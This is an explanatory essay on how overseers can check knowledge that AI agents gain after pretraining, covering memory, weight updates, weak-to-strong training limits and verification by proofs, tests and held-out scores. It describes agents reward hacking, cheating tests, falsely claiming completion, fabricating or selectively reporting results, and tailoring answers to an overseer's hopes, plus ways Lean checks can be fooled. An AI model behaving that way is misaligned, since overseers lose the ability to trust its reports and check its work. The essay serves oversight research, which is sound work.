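# Overseeing knowledge that AI models acquire after pretraining

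## What AI systems learn after pretraining and where it is kept

A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text or other data. Further training then prepares the model for use. People write example answers for it to imitate, or developers give it tasks and adjust the weights to favour whatever earned a high score, which is called reinforcement learning. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement offline in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, meaning that developers prepare the data, train the model, release it as a finished product and discard whatever it encounters in use.

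An agent is a language model together with software that lets it run programs, open files, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent that runs an experiment may learn a fact that appeared nowhere in its training text. That fact is an example of acquired knowledge, meaning facts and skills that a system learns after pretraining from experiments, tool use, deployment or further training, and could not have stated before.

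Someone has to judge what such a system reports. Safety researchers usually picture a weak supervisor, which is a person or smaller model that judges or trains a more capable one. Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI work that the overseer could not do or fully check unaided. One well-known proposal, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels in the hope that the model becomes more accurate than the supervisor. This relies on the strong model already knowing the subject, and whether that is a reasonable assumption depends on where the model gets its answer.

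### Known, derivable and unobserved answers

A training schedule sets how strongly each step of training changes a model's weights. The schedule that most laboratories used in 2020, for example, probably appears many times in a model's pretraining data. The model may represent this information internally and still not report it when asked. Researchers call such information latent knowledge, and elicitation is getting a model to report or use it.

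A model can calculate the size of the 3,000th step of a particular schedule even if it has never encountered that number. Such answers follow from information the model already has, and an overseer can in principle check the derivation.

Other answers depend on an observation that nobody has made yet. Suppose a company asks an agent to look for a better training schedule. The agent devises one, trains a small model with it, and writes a paper that reports 70.8% accuracy on a standard test. The baseline, the old schedule, scores 70.0%, a figure established by many earlier runs. No text written before the experiment contains the new result, because theory might suggest that the new schedule should help, but only a run can show how much it helps this model. The overseer, an engineer at the company, did not watch the runs.

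The engineer is "weak" here in an unusual sense. She may understand training better than the agent does and still be unable to tell whether 70.8% is right, because she lacks an observation that skill can't replace. The agent also lacked it before the experiment.

Cases like hers are common in practical work. ByteDance's Seed researchers argue in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks for agents, that private records and internal tools do not appear in training data. Even where the raw data exist, they tend to omit the trial and error behind experts' results, and new tools and discoveries keep appearing after the training text is collected.

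### The working context and logs of one task

Where the agent's 70.8% figure is stored determines what an overseer can read. It is first stored in the working context, the text available to the model during a task, which consists of its instructions, the commands it has issued and their output. When a task outgrows the context's limited length, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. The context is gone when the task ends, but a log survives if the surrounding software writes one to disk.

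One *EdgeBench* task shows how much a log can record. A GPT-5.5 agent spent 12 hours, without internet access, using detector data to rebuild the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 attempts to an automatic judge. Only 27 raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more, and that score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over the run. Along the way, the agent learned things about the task that it could not have known at the start, for instance that most of the missing points were in its curves for the speed and separation of the colliding objects. In about an hour of work on that component, 17 submissions raised the component's score from 64.2 to 89.0. An overseer with the log can follow all of this, including the 197 attempts that brought no such gain, while an overseer with only the final file sees just the last result.

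Some of what a model works out may never be logged in readable form. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two ways of running one model on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. With software that let the model carry forward notes of its own choosing, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at the "high" effort setting and 62.7% at its best setting. With software that preserved an opaque reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9% at "high". Compaction may account for part of the gap, but much of what the model had worked out about the games seems to have been in a form that the testers could store and return to it but not read. The readable part was also hard to follow, because Astra tracked the games in a shorthand it had developed itself.

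### Memory files kept between tasks

An agent can also write down what it has learned for later use. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, starts every session with a fresh context. To carry knowledge between sessions, it loads two kinds of file at the start of each one, instructions that people write and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences.

This is in some ways the most convenient place for an overseer, because she can open the file, correct it or delete it. But a note usually records a conclusion without the grounds for it. If the agent in the example writes "new schedule beats baseline, 70.8 against 70.0", next week's agent will start from that line, and neither that agent nor the engineer can tell from the line whether the claim has any support.

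*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) measures how often an agent's correct answers are supported by its stored records. The agents played Outer Wilds, a video game in which the solar system resets every 22 minutes and the player keeps only knowledge. The model's weights stayed fixed, so an agent could carry information between episodes only through its stored records. After each episode the agent answered 164 questions about the game's world and cited the part of its recorded play where it had learned each answer. Over eight episodes, the share of questions that an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly rose from 14.6% to 26.8%. After the last episode, the cited evidence supported only 59% to 68% of those correct answers, depending on which of two AI judges checked them. The rest may be lucky guesses, facts the model had read about the game, which was released in 2019, or real observations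 that it cited wrongly, and the score alone cannot distinguish these. Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third episode, 12 cited only evidence from earlier episodes, even though the agent was still reaching new places and adding records to its memory.

### Updated weights

The last place is the model itself. Online experiential learning, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, makes the passage from notes to weights unusually easy to follow. A model plays a number of games and keeps the record of each. The same model then reads the records one after another and writes general lessons from them, adding to a growing list. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this list in its context. The model in training, the student, does not, and training pushes the student to give the same answers as the teacher anyway. In symbols, it lowers

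KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | e, x) ),

averaged over the words of the student's answers. Here x is the game so far, e the list of lessons, π the student, π₀ the teacher, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. When the divergence is small, the student behaves as if it had read the lessons. The developers then release the updated model, which plays better games and supplies material for another round.

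The experiments used small models and toy puzzles whose rules the researchers had removed from the instructions. On Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a model with four billion weights solved 7.5% of puzzles without any experience, 10.9% with the raw game records in its context, 18.2% with the written lessons in its context, and 21.4% after training had moved the lessons into its weights. On Frozen Lake, a walk across a grid with holes in it, a smaller model went from 7.3% to 31.1%. These pass rates are low for easy games, but they show that a model can gain knowledge it lacked from a few dozen games and keep it without notes.

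An overseer can read the lessons as sentences before the training step, but afterward they exist only as small changes spread over billions of weights. Nothing in the loop tests whether a lesson is true. The instructions ask the model to hypothesize the rules of the game, and whatever it writes is used for training. A developer who archives the lessons, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after the training step, can at least say what the update was supposed to add.

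Other systems change their weights without first storing what they learn as text. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updated an eight-billion-weight model while it was in use. This is a form of continual learning, which covers any change to a system's memory or weights that continues during use. The model had to keep to its operator's rules while a second model, which adapted as the first improved, tried to talk it out of them. Its final success rate was 75.2%, compared with 24.1% when the researchers only placed past examples in its context and 27.2% with no adaptation. This is one model on one task, but it suggests why developers will want to store knowledge in the weights even though text is easier to inspect.

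Some commercial products already retrain their models on user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes turning users' reactions to a coding model into rewards and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In tests against the previous version, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often. Frequent retraining on users' reactions also creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task.

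### How well systems learn on the fly today

In mid-2026 there was a reasonable case that AI models hardly learned from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which has models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and fairly obscure card-driven game, and lets them take notes between attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played 30 times each and showed no improvement. They completed far fewer objectives than an experienced human, who completed 20 of 21. This was partly because of poor tactics. Damage uses up the player's cards, and an expert takes about 0.6 points of damage per round, while random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. Written advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide that helped more.

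The *EdgeBench* results, from the same month and partly on the same models, suggest the opposite. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts with no memory between them and kept the best. Both arms had the same total hours, so extra tries cannot explain the difference. I would guess that the conflict has to do with feedback.

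*EdgeBench* tasks return a score, and often a diagnosis, for every submission, while a player of Earthborne Rangers has to discover for itself what counts as an objective.

Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's best result after eight practice games with its result without practice. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that in July the gains from practice were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Epoch attributes the improvement to better note-taking. An outside audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

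GPT-6 Astra went further, reaching a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026). The move was legitimate, and the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it bypassed most of the skills the test was meant to measure. Models are also learning faster. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks where models start from similar scores, the amount the best models gain in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

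### What the overseer needs to find out

Inventing a better training method is harder than learning a game, and Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no. An agent asked to find a better training schedule may well fail, and it can still write a confident paper afterward.

An agent can write down a plausible number after a run that crashed, or without running anything. The engineer who receives the paper on the new schedule therefore has good reason to ask whether the runs happened.

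Even if the runs did happen, the 70.8% might come from a different checkpoint, an older version of the code, or a test set that overlaps with the training data. Settling this requires provenance, the record of which run, data and code produced a reported result.

Even a complete and accurate log of a run doesn't show whether the effect is real. Two runs of the same recipe, started from different random weights, end at slightly different accuracies, so a gap of 0.8 points may be luck. Replication, which means obtaining the result again through a new run or study, gives evidence on whether the effect is real.

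Finally, the agent may not report everything it found. It may have tried twenty schedules and written up only the best, or noticed that the new one fails on larger models and left that out. Even if every sentence in its paper were true, the engineer would then expect more from the schedule than the agent's evidence supports.

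## Why weak-to-strong training needs knowledge that is already there

The engineer can't tell from reading the agent's paper whether its figure of 70.8% is right, so it would help her if training could make the agent's answers more accurate than her own judgement. Weak-to-strong generalization does this for some questions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment that later work builds on. They expected it to succeed because the supervisor would only have to elicit what a strong pretrained model already knows, not teach it new capabilities.

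### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models hardly existed in 2023, so the researchers used a small language model as the supervisor instead of a person.

The researchers first use true labels to fine-tune the small model, which means training it further on one narrow task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. The small model, now the weak supervisor, then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. They call its score the strong ceiling and treat it as an estimate of the large model's full ability on the task.

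All three models take the same test, and the researchers calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The gap is 20 points and the student closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had trained on true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

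The student reaches 72%, although a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy the supervisor's mistakes and score 60%. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already represents the task and can learn to do it more easily than it can learn another model's particular errors. Their results fit this explanation, because larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the researchers had trained all of them to imitate the supervisor.

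On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 25%, but a change to the training objective raised it to nearly 80%. The new objective was

(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where f is the student's prediction, f_w is the weak label, f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as two predictions move apart. The second term rewards the student for trusting itself when it disagrees with the supervisor. For the largest students α rose to 0.75, so three quarters of the training target came from the student's own opinion. This is a good bet when that opinion reflects years of human writing on the subject. If the student is guessing, the same term makes it more confident in its guess.

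Elicitation can also fail when the model probably has the knowledge. On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the PGR was usually around 10%.

### Questions that only an experiment can answer

Now suppose that each test question instead describes two new training schedules and asks which will produce the more accurate model. Nobody has run any of the comparisons. For simplicity, suppose also that the descriptions give no clue to the outcome.

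The engineer's guesses are right half the time, and so is a student trained on them. To find the ceiling, someone has to run some of the comparisons, train a copy of the model on the true results, and test it on comparisons that were not in the training set. The copy learns the training results, but they have no bearing on the test comparisons, so it also scores 50%. There is no gap to recover, so the PGR is 0 divided by 0, and a better training method would not change that.

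We can state the limit more generally. Let x be the question, y the outcome, and K everything the model has learned so far, including any labels from fine-tuning. However developers train the model, its accuracy cannot exceed

E[ max_y P(y | x, K) ],

which is the accuracy of always choosing the likeliest outcome given x and K. More labels help only if they change what K implies about y. For a fair coin toss they never do.

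Most real experiments are more predictable than a coin toss. A model that has read a great deal about training might pick the better of two schedules 65% of the time. Weak supervision could then raise its accuracy to at most 65%, or 15 points above chance, by eliciting what the model could infer before anyone ran the experiment.

The formula can also give a perfect score to a student that has learned nothing useful. Suppose the engineer has watched a few of the runs and therefore answers 60% of the test questions correctly. The student has only her labels on other questions, so it stays at 50%, as does the ceiling. PGR is then (50 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 1. Anyone who uses PGR should first check that the ceiling is well above the supervisor. This check requires true labels, which Burns and colleagues point out nobody will have for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

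Training a model on correct answers to some questions may not improve its answers to others, even when every answer can be derived. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models got better at easy puzzles, but on hard ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

### Pretraining leakage and the image experiment

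Burns and colleagues identified a related weakness in their own experiment, which they called pretraining leakage. Their large models had read text by people who could already do the tasks. For example, the pretraining data very likely included, in some form, simple science questions much like the ones in their test. This may have made the models' abilities artificially easy to elicit. A future model might gain its most important abilities from reinforcement learning or from patterns in raw data, without seeing a person demonstrate them. Burns and colleagues expected such abilities to be harder to elicit, so they warned that their results might be too optimistic.

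Researchers tested whether weak supervision can elicit something a model never saw anyone do. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so neither student had seen a picture paired with its category. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of categorized pictures. The researchers froze each student's weights and trained a linear classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's labels. They tested the classifiers on 10,000 other photographs.

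| Student network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, which is good evidence that flawed labels can elicit latent knowledge that nobody demonstrated to the model. However, the better student closed a smaller share of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full ability, and more than ten points of that ability remained unused.

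The result does not extend to the engineer's case. The experiment removed the human labels from pretraining, but the images still contained the information that the student needed to tell, for example, that a photograph shows a dog. DINO had apparently already learned to represent similar pictures in similar ways, so the student mostly needed AlexNet's labels to learn what each group of pictures was called. The description of an untested schedule doesn't contain the schedule's accuracy in the same way.

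### Pretraining as a head start

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to specify in theory exactly what pretraining contributes. They represent learning as a search for a direction in a d-dimensional space. Each input is a point in the space, and its true label depends on how far the point lies along one hidden direction. An AI model is also a direction, which training rotates, and the weak supervisor is a fixed direction that is partly right. Pretraining uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. This helps if that direction lies near the hidden one.

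A model that skips pretraining starts in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any other. The cosine of the angle between two such directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions it is around 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that such a model makes essentially no progress even if all its labels are true, so the ceiling model does worse than the weak supervisor. The proof assumes that the task is hard, meaning that a model far from the answer gets almost no information about which direction to move in, and that the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d. With vastly more examples a random start can succeed, so the theorem is about what is feasible with a realistic amount of data.

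Yao and colleagues prove that if a pretrained student starts close enough to the hidden direction, weak labels pull it closer, until it reaches an error floor that depends on the supervisor's systematic mistakes. In their three worked examples, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the hidden direction, depending on the example, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. In one simulation, the supervisor's direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the hidden direction. A student that started at a cosine of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above soon did. Those students then slowly lost some of their advantage as further training fitted them to the supervisor's errors.

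Yao and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real language models. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved throughout pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-weight models from the same families, and the task was to predict which of two replies people would judge more helpful or more harmless. Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Over later checkpoints, the student's accuracy rose, passed the supervisor's, and then levelled off with some fluctuation. The OLMo results were similar.

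The researchers next asked which property of a checkpoint predicts success. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activations, and compared the probes' accuracy with the weak-to-strong results over the first 50 checkpoints. Probe accuracy explained 90% of the variance in those results for Pythia on harmlessness and 44% to 66% in the other three cases. The model's pretraining loss explained 26% to 45%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probes are much better predictors, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two were about equal, at 44% and 45%. Some correlation between probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy is also to be expected because both rise early in pretraining.

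This is fairly strong evidence that weak-to-strong gains depend on how much a model has already learned. However, it comes from only one kind of task, and a model can learn a lot about human preferences for chatbot replies from pretraining text.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes the idea of eliciting latent knowledge more precise with a mathematical model. In the model, a reward is the sum of several parts, one for each task, and each part depends on its own hidden direction. Pretraining has given the strong model the small subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. To train on one task, the strong model generates inputs that lie mostly in that task's subspace, and a small specialized model scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model finds the direction after about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension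 of the subspace, and that the dimension d of the full space barely matters. Standard training without this knowledge needs about d^(p−1) examples, where p measures how hard the task is and is greater than 2.

The theory was tested in a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the relevant neurons that had started close enough to the right direction reached a cosine of about 0.95 with it, and the neurons for a second task kept what they had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task's true reward, with inputs from the whole space, had not reached that alignment after 20 million steps. By then it had also turned many of the second task's neurons toward the first task, which amounts to forgetting the second task.

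The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network and only some kinds of reward. The strong model "surpasses" the weak one only in the sense that it becomes about as good at the target task and keeps its other abilities. The theory is still useful here because it separates the contributions of pretraining and the weak model. Pretraining narrows the search to 128 dimensions, and the weak model, which has already learned the task, picks out the direction within them. For an experiment that nobody has run, pretraining may still narrow the range of plausible results, but no supervisor can identify the correct one.

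### Gains that come from somewhere else

Other theorists have shown that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove this in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship and penalizes large coefficients to avoid fitting noise in the data. The teacher learns from noisy true labels and then labels fresh inputs, and the student fits those labels with its own penalty.

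Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends on whether the teacher used too small a penalty. The best penalty for the teacher is σ²γ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and γ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples. If σ² is 1 and the teacher has two examples per feature, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher that used 0.1 has fitted some of the noise. A student with more examples than features can always beat that teacher by using a suitably small penalty, which shrinks the teacher's inflated coefficients. A student with fewer examples than features can do so only under further conditions. If the teacher used 0.5 or more, no student of this kind can do better.

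Yao and colleagues discuss several other results of this sort. In one, by Medvedev and colleagues, a large network whose first layer is random and fixed outperforms a smaller teacher, provided its training stops early. Yao and colleagues accept these proofs and argue that the results complement their own, since pretraining is what makes the effect reliable in large language models. That seems fair. Moniri and Hassani also describe a mechanism that does rely on pretraining, in which the student learns an easy part of the task from the teacher and already knows the hard part.

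Burns and colleagues saw a similar cleaning effect in practice. They randomly flipped some of the true labels for science questions until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, leaving the pattern that the correct labels share.

All these gains need labels that contain some information about the truth. The ridge teacher was trained on real but noisy outcomes, and the student makes better use of that information than the teacher does. When every label is a guess about an experiment that nobody has run, the labels are only noise, so the student can't learn the truth from them.

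The supervisor may also know things that the student does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what chance would produce. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean that the models make more of the same mistakes.

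Goel and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where κ was lower, that is, where they differed more from their supervisor. The researchers attribute this to complementary knowledge, with the student picking up some of what only the supervisor knew. If so, the usual ceiling is too low, because it leaves out what the supervisor could add. A correlation across tasks does not prove this explanation, but it undermines the view that weak-to-strong training only elicits what is already in the student.

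This suggests that a model could learn a new fact from its supervisor. If the engineer had watched the runs, she could pass their results to the agent through her labels. But that would be ordinary teaching, and she would no longer need the agent to tell her what happened.

### Elicitation without a supervisor

Some methods drop the weak supervisor and rely on the model alone. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed one called internal coherence maximization. The method starts with a set of unlabelled questions and searches for the labels that fit together best in the model's own view. It scores a set of labels D by

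U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the pretrained model gives each label when predicting it from all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

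On subjects that the model knows, this works about as well as training on true labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for true labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. Wen and colleagues also had the model pick which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and the method about 80%, the same as training on true labels. Evidently the model had picked up cues in pretraining that the annotators missed or did not use.

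Wen and colleagues then designed a task to make the method fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that contained the word "sun", built pairs in which exactly one poem did, and asked the model which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing. They describe the preference as not salient to the model, meaning that its concept of a good poem did not involve mentioning the sun.

Experiments that nobody has run are a harder case than the poems. A single rule covers every pair of poems, so a person could convey it with a few true labels, but the outcomes of new experiments often follow no such rule, or none that anyone knows.

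*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a general account of why such methods work, covering Wen and colleagues' method, repeated self-training, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. On this account, each method looks for the answers that are most probable when taken together, using the pretrained model as the prior, the estimate one starts from before seeing new evidence. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

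A good prior helps when the truth is in line with past data, but it is a poor guide to a surprising result. Suppose that the new schedule helps small models and harms large ones, contrary to everything published about similar schedules. The model would expect the schedule to help both, and a search for coherence will tend to choose that answer unless the model also sees the records of the runs. This tendency follows from what the methods optimize, though none of these studies tested them on new experimental results.

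### After the experiment has been run

Once the agent runs its comparison, the result is in its working context, and perhaps in its notes. If developers later train the model on its own experience, as in online experiential learning, the result may become latent knowledge.

Weak-to-strong training now has knowledge to elicit, provided that the question changes too. The engineer could collect papers by the agent, together with the agent's working context for each one, and ask whether the paper reports what the run produced. For a few papers, she could check the original records and write down the true answer. Suppose she is right 60% of the time from reading the papers alone, a copy of the agent trained on her judgements is right 72% of the time, and a copy trained on the checked answers is right 80% of the time on papers it has not seen. The PGR is 0.6 again, but now it is meaningful. The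 ceiling is above chance because each new paper comes with the context that contains its result.

The habit of comparing a claim with the evidence and reporting the difference carries over from one paper to the next, but the evidence has to come from each new run. Training on a thousand checked papers would not teach the agent what an experiment it never ran would have shown. If the run crashed, the best the agent could do would be to report the crash.

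Even a perfect habit of honest reporting has limits. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is the case. An agent that doesn't know that its test set overlaps with its training data will honestly report a misleading score of 70.8%. And if compaction dropped the failed runs from the agent's context, it may have no knowledge of them left to elicit.

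A student may also learn to predict its supervisor instead of using what it knows. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the weak supervisor's opinion to every question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with it. An agent that writes papers for an engineer could also learn to predict its supervisor, since her instructions often reveal which result she is hoping for. If her labels reflect her hopes, a capable agent can match them without consulting its records, so at least some labels have to come from checks that don't depend on her expectations or the agent's own account.

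## Checking a discovery with a proof, a test or a score

The engineer can check some discoveries by verification, a procedure that does not depend on trusting whoever produced the result. Verification helps most where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some time, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI model, and it works even if the model did not know them at pretraining.

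In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that do research and find that the systems' claims are easiest to audit where an automatic check decides what counts as a success. For example, FunSearch, which has produced new results in mathematics, uses a language model to write programs and keeps only those that do well when an evaluator runs them. Ding and colleagues rank formal proofs at the top of the available checks, followed by running programs and physical experiments, with human judgement and the opinions of AI models near the bottom.

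### Formal proofs

A reader of an ordinary mathematics paper has to judge whether each step follows from the last. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof follows from the definitions and a few axioms, which are assumed without proof. Until recently, writing proofs this way took specialists a great deal of work. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers.

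On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A specialist may well need longer than that to check one manuscript by hand. If so, finding a result has become easier than checking it without help from a machine.

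OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a sign error, which broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, notes that these three did not. Lean's kernel catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss.

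The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would eventually notice this mistake because nobody could complete a proof. A more dangerous mistake would be to add a condition that no numbers can meet. The theorem would then be true only because it covers no cases, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

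Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One of these papers contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

A human expert can usually spot such mismatches by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. This is harder when the statement depends on definitions that Lean's standard library lacks. The company Axiom recently used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement's definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in November Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest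 ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

The overseer also has to run the check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends checking that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last condition, an author could declare the theorem an axiom and prove it in one line. Compiling can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

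Finally, the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independently written checker did not have this bug, but an attacker could combine the kernel bug with a separate bug in that checker.

An overseer can close most of these gaps by writing the formal statement herself before the agent starts. A separate program can then confirm that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. She still has to get the statement right and trust the libraries it builds on, which the Lean manual also lists as a condition for a meaningful check.

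No proof can establish that the new training schedule reaches 70.8%, because that number depends on a run.

### Programs run against tests

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the correct answers. If the program passes, the tester knows it was right on those inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible inputs. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. In practice, testers try a tiny fraction and hope that it represents the rest.

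A proof can remove that uncertainty. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the chief architect of the Lean programming language, describes how an AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

The value of such a proof depends on the definition of "correct". If the definition required only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Tests have the same weakness. For instance, checking a sorting program's answers on short lists doesn't show whether the program is too slow on long ones.

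An agent that works toward passing tests may find ways to pass without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. This is easy to measure on impossible tasks, where a program can pass only by cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time. Rates on ordinary tasks are presumably lower, but an overseer who is told only that the tests passed cannot tell whether the agent cheated. She learns more if she keeps some tests secret and runs them herself.

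### Scores on held-out data

Most discoveries in machine learning are claims about performance. Developers check them by measuring the finished model on examples held out from training. The engineer could collect 10,000 new test questions and then score the agent's checkpoint on them in minutes, even if the agent had spent weeks looking for the schedule.

The score would tell her how accurate this checkpoint is on questions like these, within a margin that she can calculate. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error is

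√( p(1 − p) / n ).

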